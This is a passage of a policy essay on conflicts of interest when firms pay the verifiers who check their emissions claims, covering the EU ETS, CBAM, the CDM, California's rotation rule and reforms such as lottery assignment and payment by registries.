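# Conflicts of interest among verifiers paid by the firms whose emissions they check

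## How paid verification of emissions claims works

To verify an emissions claim, an outside body checks a firm's figure for the greenhouse gases it has emitted, or for the emissions it says it has avoided. These figures affect what firms pay and earn, because emissions trading systems charge firms by the tonne and offset markets let them sell the tonnes they have avoided. Public authorities leave most of the checking to private companies called verifiers, which examine a claim and issue an opinion on it.

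In most schemes, the firm that makes the claim also chooses, hires and pays its verifier, an arrangement called client-paid verification. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) attribute a conflict of interest to this arrangement, in financial accounting and food safety as much as in environmental audits, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to make the report more favorable. People disagree about whether strict rules can contain that conflict or whether someone other than the firm has to pay. The disagreement now matters outside climate policy too, because US lawmakers have begun to give private auditors a role in overseeing AI developers.

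### From the fuel meter to the authority

In the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a power station or factory must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Allowances cost money, so an operator gains by underreporting emissions.

Before the operator measures anything, it writes a monitoring plan that sets down its fuels, meters and methods. A national regulator, the "competent authority", has to approve the plan. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a guide for operators, gives the most common method for a plant that burns fuel as a simple product:

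emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

A firm calculates its emissions from burning fuel by multiplying the tonnes of fuel, the energy in each tonne, the carbon dioxide per unit of energy, and the share of the carbon that burns. For example, a hypothetical plant that uses 100,000 tonnes of coal at 25 gigajoules a tonne, with 0.09 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule and complete burning, emits 225,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Because instruments are imperfect, the rules allow some uncertainty in these figures. At one of the precision levels, the fuel quantity may be uncertain by up to 1.5% either way.

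An operator reports its total emissions for the year and needs a verifier to check the report. According to *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a European Commission guide for operators, each operator contracts with its own verifier and pays for the work. The operator can hire a verifier from another member state, since member states generally have to recognise one another's accredited verifiers. The regulator that will rely on the verifier's opinion takes no part in choosing the verifier and has no contract with it.

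The regulator relies on accreditation, the formal recognition that a verifier is competent and impartial. A national accreditation body, separate from the regulator, grants it. The body's assessors read the verifier's files, visit its offices and watch its staff work on some site visits. They return every year, and a certificate lasts five years at most. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a guide to the whole process, describes how experts from other countries' accreditation bodies evaluate each national body.

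*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (European Commission, 2018) is the main EU law on how verifiers check emissions reports. The verifier works out where errors are likely, traces figures back to their source, redoes calculations, compares the data with outside records and normally visits the plant. If it finds an error, it tells the operator, who must correct it. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra hours when errors turn up, which gives it at least a small financial reason to find some. A colleague who did none of the work then reviews the file.

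The verifier gives its finished opinion to its client, the operator, which files it with the regulator, together with the emissions report, by 31 March. If the opinion is favourable, the verified figure normally becomes the number of allowances the plant owes. If it is unfavourable, the regulator has to make its own estimate, which errs towards higher emissions, so the operator may pay for more tonnes than it emitted. The regulator can also run spot checks, ask for the verifier's internal file and report missed errors to the accreditation body.

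Since January 2026, plants outside the EU have also had to pay verifiers to check their emissions under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the carbon in imported goods. The European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* (2026) gives verifiers more to do than they have in the EU ETS, because they must assess the monitoring plan as well as the data.

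The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) requires a verifier to check an airline's report on its warming effects other than carbon dioxide if the airline enters its own data or uses its own calculations. As a small exception, the report counts as verified without a verifier if an approved IT system fills it in and the airline supplies and changes nothing.

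### What a favourable opinion promises

A favourable opinion means that the verifier is fairly confident the report contains no *material* misstatement, not that the figure is exactly right. Errors are material if, alone or added together, they exceed a set share of reported emissions. In the EU ETS that share is 5% for most plants and 2% for the largest category. For the invented coal plant, 5% is 11,250 tonnes, worth €787,500 at an equally invented price of €70 an allowance. That sum can be compared with the verifier's fee, discussed below.

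The European Commission insists that materiality "is not a tolerance band". Operators must in principle correct every error the verifier finds, even those below the 5% threshold, and a verifier may treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. The threshold mainly determines how thoroughly the verifier checks and when it must refuse a favourable opinion. However, an error below the threshold still goes through if nobody finds it.

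Verifiers give their opinions at one of two levels of assurance. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and the verifier states that the report is free of material misstatements. *Limited assurance* is moderate, and the verifier states only that it has found nothing to suggest that the report is wrong. A verifier giving reasonable assurance examines the plant's own controls on its data, while one giving limited assurance might not test them at all. Both EU schemes require reasonable assurance.

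Verification depends heavily on judgement. The verifier decides how many records to sample, whether an unusual figure needs a better explanation, and whether the explanation it gets is good enough. It can favour its client in each of these decisions without writing anything false.

### How an offset project differs

The operator of a factory in the EU ETS reports how much the factory emitted, while the developer of an offset project sells credits that each represent one tonne of emissions avoided or removed. The developer's claim depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the project.

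The best-documented case is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol scheme that credited emission cuts in developing countries. Its accredited verifiers were called designated operational entities (DOEs). *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a report for the conservation group WWF (Schneider and Mohr, 2010), describes them as an extended arm of the CDM's Executive Board, although project developers and operators hired and paid them.

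DOEs sold two services, validation and verification. Before a project could earn anything, a DOE validated it by examining its design document, including its baseline (the emissions expected without the project) and its additionality (the condition that the project would not have gone ahead without the credit money). If the DOE was satisfied, it sent the project to the Board for registration. Once the project was running, a DOE verified its emissions cuts by checking the monitoring reports for a past period. If the cuts had happened as claimed, the DOE asked the Board to issue credits. The Board both accredited the verifiers and ruled on the projects they approved, two jobs that the EU keeps separate.

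Suppose a wind farm generates 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year and displaces grid power that would have emitted 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (both numbers are invented). It claims 80,000 credits. At verification, a designated operational entity (DOE) can read the electricity meter to confirm the output. But the meter can't show whether the developer would have built the wind farm without the credits, in which case they represent no extra reduction. That judgement was made earlier, at validation.

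Buyers also have less reason to press for accurate checks, because a firm that buys a credit to meet a legal limit can use it just as well if the tonne it represents is fictitious, as long as the credit stays valid.

### Bias, incompetence and claims that nobody can check

The verifier's fee explains only some of the errors in verified figures. At the coal plant, a biased verifier might notice that the delivery records don't match the reported fuel and let it pass because it wants next year's contract. An incompetent verifier might send someone who doesn't understand the records and misses the mismatch. At the wind farm, even an honest and skilled verifier can get it wrong, because no available evidence settles whether the developer needed the credits.

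It matters which of these happened, because the remedies have little in common. Changing who pays might cure bias, but it teaches nobody to read a fuel record. Training and tighter accreditation might help with incompetence. If nobody can check the claim, the scheme needs a different rule about what earns a credit. (An honest verifier does have one option in that position, which is to decline. EU verifiers can report that they lacked the evidence to reach an opinion. A verifier under commercial pressure may be slow to use that option, so an uncheckable claim also gives bias more room.)

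All three appear in the CDM's record. Schneider and Mohr found that recurring reasons for the Board's temporary suspensions of DOEs included unqualified staff, missing evidence of an independent technical review and neglect of internal quality procedures. One DOE had approved projects whose additionality it doubted. They also found that the rules on additionality were unclear or missing in places, so the Board and the DOEs read them differently. Only the approval despite doubts looks much like bias, and even that doesn't establish the motive. A missing technical review could come from cost-cutting, carelessness or a wish not to find problems.

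Errors that mostly favour the client do not necessarily show that a verifier is biased. An incompetent verifier should make mistakes in both directions, but the client sees the findings before they are final. It will protest at a mistake that costs it money and may keep quiet about one that saves it money, so the remaining errors can favour the client even if the verifier is unbiased. Comparing the same verifiers under two different payment arrangements would give much stronger evidence than the direction of their errors.

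### Side business and the fee itself

Discussions of "conflict of interest" in verification often run together two problems that need separating.

One kind of conflict comes from a verifier's other financial ties to its client. The verifier might own part of the client, or the client part of it. Its consulting arm might have designed the client's monitoring system, so that it is checking its own firm's work. A verifier can sell the shares or turn down the consulting job and still work as a verifier, and EU law bars it from verifying where such ties exist.

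The fee itself also creates a conflict of interest. Even a verifier with no shares in the firm, no consulting business and no personal ties to its staff is paid by the firm whose report it might have to reject, and that firm can hire another verifier the next year. Banning side business does not remove this conflict. The European Commission's CBAM guidance lists payment by the operator ("source of revenue") separately from reviewing one's own work as a risk to impartiality. But EU rules treat payment by the operator as a risk to manage, while they treat ownership and consulting ties as grounds for refusing the client.

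### The incentive as a formula

Suppose a verifier has found a serious error that the client refuses to correct. An adverse report may lose the client. A lenient one may cost the verifier a good deal more, but only if somebody finds out. In money terms, leniency pays when

q × n × f > s × L

where q is the chance that an adverse report loses the client, n is the number of years of business at stake, f is the yearly profit from that client, s is the chance that someone catches the leniency, and L is the verifier's loss if that happens.

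For illustration, suppose q is 0.5, n is 5, f is €5,000 and L is €1 million. The expected cost of honesty is then 0.5 × 5 × €5,000, or €12,500. If s is 1%, the expected cost of leniency is €10,000, so a lenient verifier is €2,500 better off on average. If s is 20%, the expected cost of leniency rises to €200,000, far more than that of honesty. The two costs are equal when s is 1.25%.

On these numbers, client payment is harmless if detection is even moderately likely, but corrupting if detection is very rare. This is roughly where the two sides disagree, and the formula can't settle it because it doesn't give the value of s.

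These variables help sort the proposed reforms. If a regulator assigns the verifier, the client can't retaliate and q falls towards zero. A ban on consulting keeps f down. Adding €20,000 a year of consulting profit to the example raises the break-even s from 1.25% to 6.25%. Rotation, a rule that an auditor or audit firm must leave a client after a set number of years, can reduce n only if the firm has to leave. Under the EU rules in force in January 2025 (European Commission, 2025), the individual lead auditor must take a three-year break after five consecutive years at an installation, but the verification firm may keep the client, so its n doesn't change.

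A back-check, meaning an unannounced second measurement by someone else, raises s. If there is a 20% chance of a back-check, half of all back-checks expose the leniency, and the accreditation body acts on half of those, s is 5%. L depends on the size of the verifier. A verifier would lose €1 million if it lost 40 clients like the one in the example for five years each. A verifier with four such clients has only €100,000 to lose, so leniency is profitable for it unless s is above 12.5%.

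The formula omits several factors, some of which make leniency more likely and others less. It treats leniency as a single act, though a verifier may have to go easy every year to keep the client. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 4.9% over five years, which is enough to reverse the first result above. If word gets around that a verifier is strict, one adverse report may lose it more than one client. A lenient verifier can also save money by skipping work. Duflo and colleagues report that in the Indian state of Gujarat the market price of an environmental audit was often lower than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors never took some of them. Some verifiers will also refuse to sign a false opinion at any price.

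The largest omission is unconscious bias. The formula describes a verifier who knows the truth and weighs whether to report it. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and coauthors, who argue that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests can't stay impartial even if they try. Such a verifier sincerely finds a doubtful explanation convincing when it comes from a client it has known for years. It doesn't think it is being lenient, so it has no reason to consider s or L.

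## The case for client payment under strict accreditation

Defenders of client payment generally accept that the fee gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. They think a scheme can outweigh that reason if it controls who may work as a verifier, monitors the firms it admits and can withdraw their accreditation. In the formula, strict accreditation raises s, the chance that someone catches a lenient verifier, and L, what that verifier then loses. It does not change q, because the client can still leave.

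Officials who ran a scheme made the case for client payment in the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* (2009). The panel advised the CDM's Executive Board on which verifiers to accredit. In September 2009 it considered whether the Board should also hire them, and decided against it.

### What the client's choice is good for

In late 2008, some sectors had three accredited verifiers or fewer. Project developers waited a long time for verification, and therefore for their credits, and the panel feared that some would default on their contracts. By September 2009 the Board had accredited many more firms, and the panel expected competition among them to shorten the delays. But it was wary of another shortage. It responded to a proposal to cap verifiers' fees by saying that a cap could reduce the supply of verification and that someone should first study the effects thoroughly.

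Matching plants with verifiers is a much larger task in the EU ETS. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a set of official carbon market statistics, lists 8,704 power stations and factories in the scheme in 2024 and 94 accredited verifiers. The list has no entry for Italy, so the true number of verifiers is probably higher. Nearly all of those plants need a verifier's opinion by 31 March. Operators find their own verifiers, often abroad. Sweden had accredited three, and another eight with foreign accreditation were active there. If a regulator took over the hiring, it would have to make thousands of matches a year.

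The verifier also has to suit the plant. A cement kiln and an oil refinery call for different knowledge, and the operator knows what its own site involves. Under the European Commission's 2018 regulation on verification, each accreditation covers only named industrial activities, and every team needs someone who understands how such a plant monitors its emissions and someone who speaks the language the work requires. Verifiers also recommend improvements and check a year later whether the operator has made them, which is easier for a firm that verified the plant the year before.

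A verifier also has a reputation to protect. It sells opinions that an authority will accept, so losing its accreditation would end that whole business. The EU figures give an average of about 93 plants per verifier. If each plant brings in €5,000 of profit a year, as in the earlier example, losing five years of this business would cost a verifier about €2.3 million. The break-even value of s then falls from 1.25% to about 0.54%. Small verifiers have much less to lose than this average, but the calculation shows why defenders put so much trust in the threat of exclusion.

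Clients have their own reason to avoid a verifier that might be suspended. When the CDM's Board suspended a DOE, the DOE could carry on with much of the work under its existing contracts, but it could not submit new requests to register projects or issue credits, so its clients had to wait. The CDM Accreditation Panel wanted the Board to publish information on each DOE's performance, partly to reduce this risk to developers. On this argument, letting clients choose improves quality, because a sensible developer picks the firm least likely to be suspended. I think this is the defenders' best point, but it depends on the Board catching leniency. If the Board rarely notices lenient work, a developer can hire a lenient verifier with little risk that it will be suspended.

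Client payment also means that emitters, rather than taxpayers, pay for verification. That is not a reason to let emitters choose their verifiers, though, because a regulator could collect the fee and hire the verifier itself.

A last argument for client payment is that the EU requires verifiers to be independent of the regulator as well as the operator. A verifier that relied on a ministry for work might try to please it, and the ministry might want to protect a national steel industry. That worry is reasonable, but the requirement does not necessarily rule out payment by a regulator. EU lawmakers already accept that a verifier can be independent of an operator that pays it, and they could take the same view of a regulator.

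### The panel's 2009 paper

The governments that had joined the Kyoto Protocol asked the Board to look at ways of making DOEs more impartial, and the Board passed the task to its panel, which dealt first with DOEs' side business. The CDM's basic rules let a DOE help to develop or finance projects if it could show that this did not affect its judgement. The panel thought a complete ban on such work would remove the risk but shut out firms that had built skills and market share in consulting. It also thought that allowing the work without limits was too dangerous. It decided that a DOE should not validate or verify for a client if it, or a related body, had done anything for that client other than independent assessment.

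On the question of who should hire, the panel granted the main point at once. Hiring by the Board, it wrote, "eliminates any potential temptations". It then listed six difficulties:

- Verifiers could not plan their staffing, because they would not know how many projects they would get, or in which sectors and regions. The Board, for its part, would not know which verifiers had staff free, and might give a contract to one that could not do the work.
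- The Board would not know everything about the other business of a verifier and its related companies, so it might appoint one with a conflict of interest.
- If the Board rejected a project because the verifier had been incompetent, it was unclear whether the Board or the verifier would be legally liable.
- The Board might face many disputes over how it shared out projects.
- Running the system fairly and transparently would take a great deal of organising.
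- Someone would have to work out how to pay the verifiers.

The panel gave each of these problems a few lines and did not estimate what any of them would cost. Most look like problems a competent administrator could work on. Verifiers that compete for clients can't foresee next year's workload either. A regulator can ask verifiers to declare their free capacity and business ties before it assigns them work, and assigning the work by lottery leaves less to dispute. In the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Liability is a harder problem because the Board ruled on every project. If it had also picked the verifier, a developer whose project failed could have blamed it for both the choice of verifier and the ruling.

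The list contains little about accuracy. A verifier with too few staff or a hidden conflict might do worse work when hired by the Board than when hired by a client. Otherwise, the panel gave no reason to expect verifiers hired by the Board to report less honestly, and its opening concession is a reason to expect them to report more honestly.

The panel also did not rule out hiring by the Board. In another annex to the same report, it suggested that the Board might contract a DOE directly to finish a suspended DOE's projects, and it recommended further analysis of the idea. This would have been a far smaller job than hiring for the whole scheme, but it would have raised the same questions about liability and payment.

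The panel recommended keeping direct hiring by project developers and using stricter accreditation standards and better assessments to "ensure that only competent and impartial DOEs are operating in the market". This was a demanding aim for a scheme whose Board suspended two large verifiers, SGS and TÜV SÜD, in 2009 and 2010. At the same September meeting, the panel recorded a general concern about whether DOEs and applicants met the existing competence requirements.

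### The EU rules as a working design

The EU ETS has a much more detailed version of what the panel had in mind. Article 43 of the European Commission's 2018 regulation determines whether a verifier may take the coal plant from the earlier example as a client.

No part of the verifier's legal entity may own the plant's operator or be owned by it. The verifier must also be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances. It may not verify a plant's emissions if it has helped develop the monitoring method, drafted the monitoring plan or emissions report, or given technical help with the system that produces the data.

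An operator can't avoid the consulting ban by hiring the verifier's sister company. Article 43 extends the ban to consultancies whose relations with the verifier threaten its impartiality. The warning signs include shared owners, managers, staff, finances and marketing, as well as commissions for referring clients. The verifier can subcontract part of the checking, but it must sign the contract with the operator, carry out the independent review and issue the report itself. Freelancers who work on the verification must declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest.

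The independent reviewer, who took no part in the checking, must be as qualified as a lead auditor. The reviewer's job is to challenge missing or contradictory information and to follow the data trail far enough to see whether the file supports the draft opinion.

If the verifier returns to the coal plant the next year, it must consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures of its own choosing to reduce it. The Commission added this duty in 2020, along with a three-year break for lead auditors after five consecutive years at an installation. Until then, the regulation required a break only for lead auditors who had done six annual verifications for the same airline. The five years count only from January 2021, so no lead auditor had to take the new break before 2026. A second amendment, in 2024, extended similar rules to companies that supply fuel for uses such as road transport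 and heating.

National accreditation bodies enforce these rules. They may not own shares in a verifier or sell consultancy. They carry out surveillance every year and can call an extraordinary assessment at any time. They must decide within three months whether a complaint is valid. Their association, European Accreditation, publishes the *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), which has a binding annex on impartiality and independence so that assessors in different countries follow the same text.

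The accreditation body must suspend a verifier, or narrow the range of activities it may verify, if the verifier seriously breaches the rules or persistently fails to meet them. The body must withdraw accreditation if the verifier does not fix the cause of a suspension, if it deliberately gives false information or conceals information, or if a court convicts a top manager or a member of its verification staff of fraud. These decisions take effect as soon as the verifier is told of them, though it can appeal.

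The design guards thoroughly against conflicts from side business but is much weaker against the conflict created by the fee. The operator of the coal plant still picks the verifier and can drop it after a strict report. The independent reviewer might catch a careless auditor, but the reviewer works for the firm that would lose the contract. The lead auditor's three-year break changes little, since a colleague from the same firm can take over. As the rule is worded, an auditor who skips a year before reaching five in a row may never have to take the break at all.

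Replacing the lead auditor helps with unconscious bias, because the new one hasn't known the plant's staff for years. But five years is a long time to wait for a replacement, and the new auditor starts with a file that the old one wrote.

### What the border levy's rules add

The European Commission kept nearly all of the EU ETS model when it wrote rules for verifiers under CBAM, the EU's border levy on carbon. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, has almost the same bans on ownership and consulting, rules on five-year certificates, and grounds for suspension and withdrawal. As in the EU ETS, a verifier has to tell its accreditation body by 15 November each year which plants it plans to verify, when, and with which staff.

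Some of the new wording tightens control. Verifiers must evaluate their staff's performance at least once a year, while the EU ETS rule requires this only "regularly". The regulation explicitly requires a verifier that subcontracts work to have the operator's consent and independent evidence that the subcontractor is impartial, while the EU ETS regulation only refers to a technical standard. Accreditation bodies report the results of their surveillance, any complaints and their responses to the national authority, which must pass the reports to the Commission and the authorities of the other member states. This should make it harder for a verifier's poor record in one country to go unnoticed in another.

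Other changes loosen the rules. Accreditation bodies can do their yearly inspection of a verifier's office by video, and the independent reviewer needs only an ordinary auditor's qualifications, not a lead auditor's. The break for lead auditors has also become easy to avoid, because it applies after five annual verifications of a plant only if no other lead auditor has verified the plant in that time. A verifier with two lead auditors can send the second one once every few years and keep the first in place indefinitely.

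The Commission also opened accreditation to firms based outside the EU, to get more applicants and lower costs. This is the capacity argument again, and it is strong here because the plants are spread around the world. But an EU authority with doubts about a foreign steelworks can't inspect it as easily as one in the EU, so it has to rely more on the verifier.

### California makes the firm leave as well

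California also lets companies that report their emissions hire their own verifiers, but it limits how long they can keep them. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports*, as they stood in September 2024, a company may not use the same verification firm or individual verifier for more than six consecutive years. It must then wait at least three years before using them again. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, has since listed this section for amendment, so the details may have changed.

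To prevent some ways of avoiding the limit, the drafters included certain other audits of the same operations in the six years, such as certification of an environmental management system. The period starts with the first contract for any of this work and does not restart if the plant is sold.

This rule reduces n in the formula. With the earlier figures, a verifier in its first year with a client can hope for five more years of business, so the break-even s is 1.25%. In the fifth year it can hope for only one more, and the break-even s falls to 0.25%. In the sixth year the verifier has nothing to lose by being strict with that client, unless it hopes to win the client back after the three-year gap or worries about its reputation with other clients.

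Changing firms also triggers a full verification, even in years when an earlier clean opinion would usually let the company choose a less intensive one. At least once every six years or so, a different firm therefore examines everything and may find errors its predecessor let through. This resembles a back-check, except that the company knows it is coming and chooses who does it.

The cost of a full verification doesn't discourage a company from dropping a strict verifier after an adverse opinion, which is when a deterrent matters. The adverse opinion also triggers a full verification the next year, so the company faces the larger job whether it keeps the verifier or switches.

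California also collects the kind of information that the CDM panel thought the Board would lack. On the California Air Resources Board's *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* form (2019), the verification firm describes how it looked for ties to the client and the client's related companies, and rates its own risk of a conflict as high, medium or low. Firms submit these assessments to the agency online, according to its *Mandatory GHG Reporting* page, and individual verifiers must apply for reaccreditation every three years. Self-rating is an obvious weakness, but the agency still has a record for each pairing of verifier and client, and it would need much the same record if it assigned the verifiers itself.

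If verification firms must rotate, each change loses the old verifier's knowledge of the plant, and the rule works only where operators have other verifiers to turn to. In 2024, Estonia had accredited only one verifier for installations, though three accredited in other countries were also active there. A six-year limit on firms could leave an operator there with little choice, which is one reason a scheme might prefer to rotate individuals instead of firms.

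### The EU's record of measures against verifiers

Accreditation can outweigh the influence of the client's fee only if accreditation bodies use their powers, or if verifiers at least believe they would. The European Commission's statistics give some idea of how often accreditation bodies use these powers.

| Measure or finding, EU ETS, 2024 | Number | Countries reporting any |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about verifiers | 45 | Denmark, Germany, Romania, Spain |
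| Breaches of the rules by verifiers ("non-conformities") | 50 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Ireland, Norway |
| Verifiers suspended | 1 | Romania |
| Accreditations withdrawn | 0 | none |
| Accreditations narrowed in scope | 2 | Denmark, France |

So accreditation bodies suspended about one verifier in a hundred and expelled none. That 1% can't be used as s, the chance of catching a verifier that has been lenient, because nobody knows how many of the 94 were lenient. One suspension would be a detection rate of 50% if two were lenient, but only 2.5% if 40 were. The statistics also don't give the reason for the Romanian suspension, which might have had nothing to do with leniency.

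The other rows probably reflect differences in record-keeping more than differences between verifiers. No country appears in both the first row and the second. Croatia, with three accredited verifiers, reported 23 breaches, while Germany, with 17 verifiers, reported no breaches but eight complaints. Denmark, also with three verifiers, received 14 complaints in 2024 and resolved another 36 from earlier years. Verifiers are unlikely to differ this much between countries, so one authority is probably filing as a complaint what another would log as a breach or settle with a phone call. Nor are complaints necessarily about leniency, since operators can also complain that their verifier was too strict.

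Regulators' checks are better evidence for the defenders. Of the 24 countries that reported what share of installations' emissions reports they analysed in detail, more than half gave 100%, although Germany gave 27% and Sweden 5%. Across the whole scheme, authorities rejected 37 reports from installations that verifiers had already checked, 14 of them for breaking the rules and 23 for other reasons. That is about 0.4% of installations, and 30 of the 37 were in France. Defenders can argue from these figures that regulators look closely and find little wrong, but the figures may not be comparable across countries. The Netherlands reported analysing every report in detail and listed no rejections, while France analysed 30% and rejected 30 reports, which suggests that countries use "in detail" and "rejected" differently. An authority that works from the operator's own documents may also miss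 what a lenient verifier agreed to overlook, such as delivery records missing from the file.

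## The case against letting the audited firm choose and pay

A scheme may suspend few verifiers and reject few reports because its verifiers are honest, or because they are lenient and nobody notices. Critics of client payment expect leniency and largely agree on the reasons, but they disagree about what to do. Some would keep private verifiers but have someone other than the audited firm choose and pay them. Others think offset credits are too uncertain for private auditors to guarantee, so schemes should stop relying on auditors to do so.

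### How a client ends up with a lenient verifier

Offset verifiers know that a developer is unlikely to rehire one that rejects many of its credits. Developers don't have to say so, so an investigator who looks for evidence of pressure may find none. Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, explain the problem in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*.

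A developer can also change verifiers in the middle of an audit. If the first verifier raises an objection that the developer can't answer, the developer can hire another before the first issues an opinion. The *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) describes this as "opinion shopping", a term used by participants in a working group that included verifiers, developers and registries (which write the rules for projects and issue the credits). The report was published by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets a quality standard for carbon credits. The group recommended that registries stop developers from switching while findings remain open, and that every audit end in a formal outcome within a set time, such as a year. Otherwise an audit can stay open indefinitely, and the next verifier sees no negative opinion on record. The group gave no figures for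 how often developers switch verifiers this way.

Price competition weakens audits even when nobody wants a favourable result. Suppose a proper audit takes ten days at €1,000 a day, and a rival offers to do it for €6,000. A developer that only needs a signature will take the cheaper offer, and the rival must leave out four days of work or lose money. Duflo and colleagues reported prices in Gujarat that were too low to cover a proper audit. The ICVCM's working group suggested that registries publish the number of auditor days they expect for each kind of project, to discourage underpaid audits.

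### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore blamed unconscious bias for bad audits by honest accountants. Giles and Coglianese apply this argument to offsets and describe two experiments from the research on the bias. In one, researchers asked auditors to imagine representing the seller in an invented transaction. The auditors had nothing to gain, but they viewed the seller's position more favourably than people who did not represent the seller. In the other, researchers tried to correct the bias by making financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small board, but the auditors sided with the client even more.

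The first experiment is a problem for reformers as well as for defenders of client payment. If bias can arise without a fee, sending the fee by another route may not remove it unless the auditor also sees someone other than the firm as the client. The second experiment casts some doubt on internal reviews like the one the EU requires, although a colleague reading the file is different from a board asking the auditor to defend it. Neither experiment shows how large the bias is in a real audit, where auditors have records to check and a reputation to protect.

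Bias also needs room for judgement, and offsets leave a lot of it. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single offset audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Suppose 20 of them are factors multiplied together in the calculation, and the auditor accepts a value 2% too generous for each. The project then earns about 1.49 times the credits it deserves (1.02^20), although no single judgement looks unreasonable. The coal plant's emissions formula has only four factors. If each is 1% too low, the total is 3.9% too low, which is within the EU's 5% threshold for most plants.

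A back-check could still expose errors like these afterwards, even if the auditor sincerely believed the figures.

### Assigning verifiers by lottery

The most direct reform takes the choice of verifier away from the firm. Transparency International U.S.'s factsheet *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) proposes drawing verifiers at random from a qualified pool. Mongabay reports that Renoster, a company that rates carbon credits, published a fuller design in 2024. It would assign verifiers the way US courts assign judges, pay them from a global fund, and give them a bonus for finding credits a developer should not have claimed.

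In one possible version of this scheme, the firm files its claim and pays a levy into a common fund. An administrator rules out verifiers that lack the right expertise or have ties to the firm, then picks one of the rest at random. The fund pays the verifier a fee fixed before the work begins. The verifier sends its opinion to the administrator, and the firm can't replace the verifier, which brings q in the formula close to zero.

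Participants in the ICVCM's working group objected to fixed or standardised fees because they thought complex audits would be understaffed. But a flat fee in this design only has to be independent of the audit's result. The administrator could multiply the days a project of that type normally needs by a standard daily rate, so a verifier would earn more for auditing a large forest project than a small wind farm. The group's proposal to publish expected auditor days would supply most of the information needed to set these fees.

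A verifier with a guaranteed fee can also profit by doing less work, so somebody still has to check what it did. Renoster's bonus would give verifiers a reason to look harder, but it would also reward them for rejecting good credits, so developers would need a way to appeal. At €0.50 for each rejected credit, a verifier that rejected all 80,000 of the earlier wind farm's credits would collect €40,000, which could easily exceed its fee.

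If the levy were charged on each credit issued, the fund's income would rise whenever verifiers approved too many credits. Charging it at filing, based on the project's size, would avoid this.

### Payment by the buyer or the registry

Verra, a Washington non-profit that runs the largest registry in the voluntary market, has defended client payment. In *Beyond the Headlines*, it says that the party seeking certification typically pays for the audit, and asks, "Who else would?"

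At Isometric, a registry for credits from removing carbon dioxide from the air, the registry pays the verifier and the buyer pays the registry. Isometric described the arrangement in an application to ICROA, an industry body that endorses crediting programmes. The ICROA's *Isometric Assessment Framework* (2024) includes the application, which gives the buyer's fee as:

fee = verification price per tonne × tonnes ordered

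Isometric charges the buyer for each tonne ordered, and the developer pays Isometric nothing. The price per tonne is higher when the removal is harder to measure. Because the fee depends on the tonnes ordered, Isometric earns the same however many the verifier approves. At a hypothetical price of $20 per tonne, the fee on an order of 10,000 tonnes is $200,000 whether 10,000 tonnes pass or only 6,000. On orders of $25,000 or more, the buyer pays half at the start and the rest in equal annual instalments, whatever the delivery schedule.

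Isometric chooses the verifier, according to its guide for developers, *Validation and verification*. Its scientists first go through the project's documents with the developer. Isometric then invites bids from accredited verifiers and picks one based on experience with that kind of project, knowledge of the regulations and availability. Under the rules in the 2023 application, verifiers must rotate every five years.

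This removes the developer's hold over the verifier, but the verifier then depends on Isometric for repeat work, so Isometric's incentives matter. Its fee doesn't depend on how many credits it issues, but it needs future orders, and a developer that dislikes strict audits can look for buyers who will accept credits from another registry. The model was also small when ICROA reviewed it in early 2024, with fewer than ten registered projects and fewer than 100,000 credits issued. Its example shows that a registry can run such a system, but not that its verifiers are more accurate.

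The same arrangement would help less at a registry that earns money from every credit it issues. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld 2025), a report for Transparency International U.S., puts Verra's income from issuance fees at $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue. If Verra hired the verifiers and kept those fees, it would still earn more from a lenient audit than from a strict one. Having the registry pay verifiers therefore makes sense only if the registry also changes what it charges for.

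Buyers could hire the verifiers instead. That might work for a buyer that would suffer if its credits proved worthless. But Coglianese points out that buyers generally want more credits at lower prices, and a buyer that only wants to advertise itself as carbon neutral has little reason to pay for a strict audit.

The ICVCM's working group discussed having registries pay verifiers but did not recommend it. Participants thought that either model could work if designed carefully, and that a new payer would not remove every conflict. They preferred smaller changes, such as requiring clients to pay much of the fee before they know the result. Some suggested having a neutral third party release the money. These measures stop a client from withholding this year's fee, but the client can still give next year's contract to another verifier, so q hardly changes. The group's caution is weak evidence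 against bigger reforms, because its members included Verra and several verification firms, which have a stake in the present system. Isometric also took part.

### Appointment by the regulator, and the 2009 objections

A regulator could also hire verifiers itself. For example, it might invite bids to check every cement kiln in a region for three years and charge each operator for its share. Unlike a lottery, this lets the regulator pick the best-qualified firm and the verifier plan its staffing. However, if the lowest bid wins, verifiers will again compete on price.

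The CDM Accreditation Panel considered hiring by the CDM's Executive Board in 2009 and listed six difficulties. Some have fairly good answers by now.

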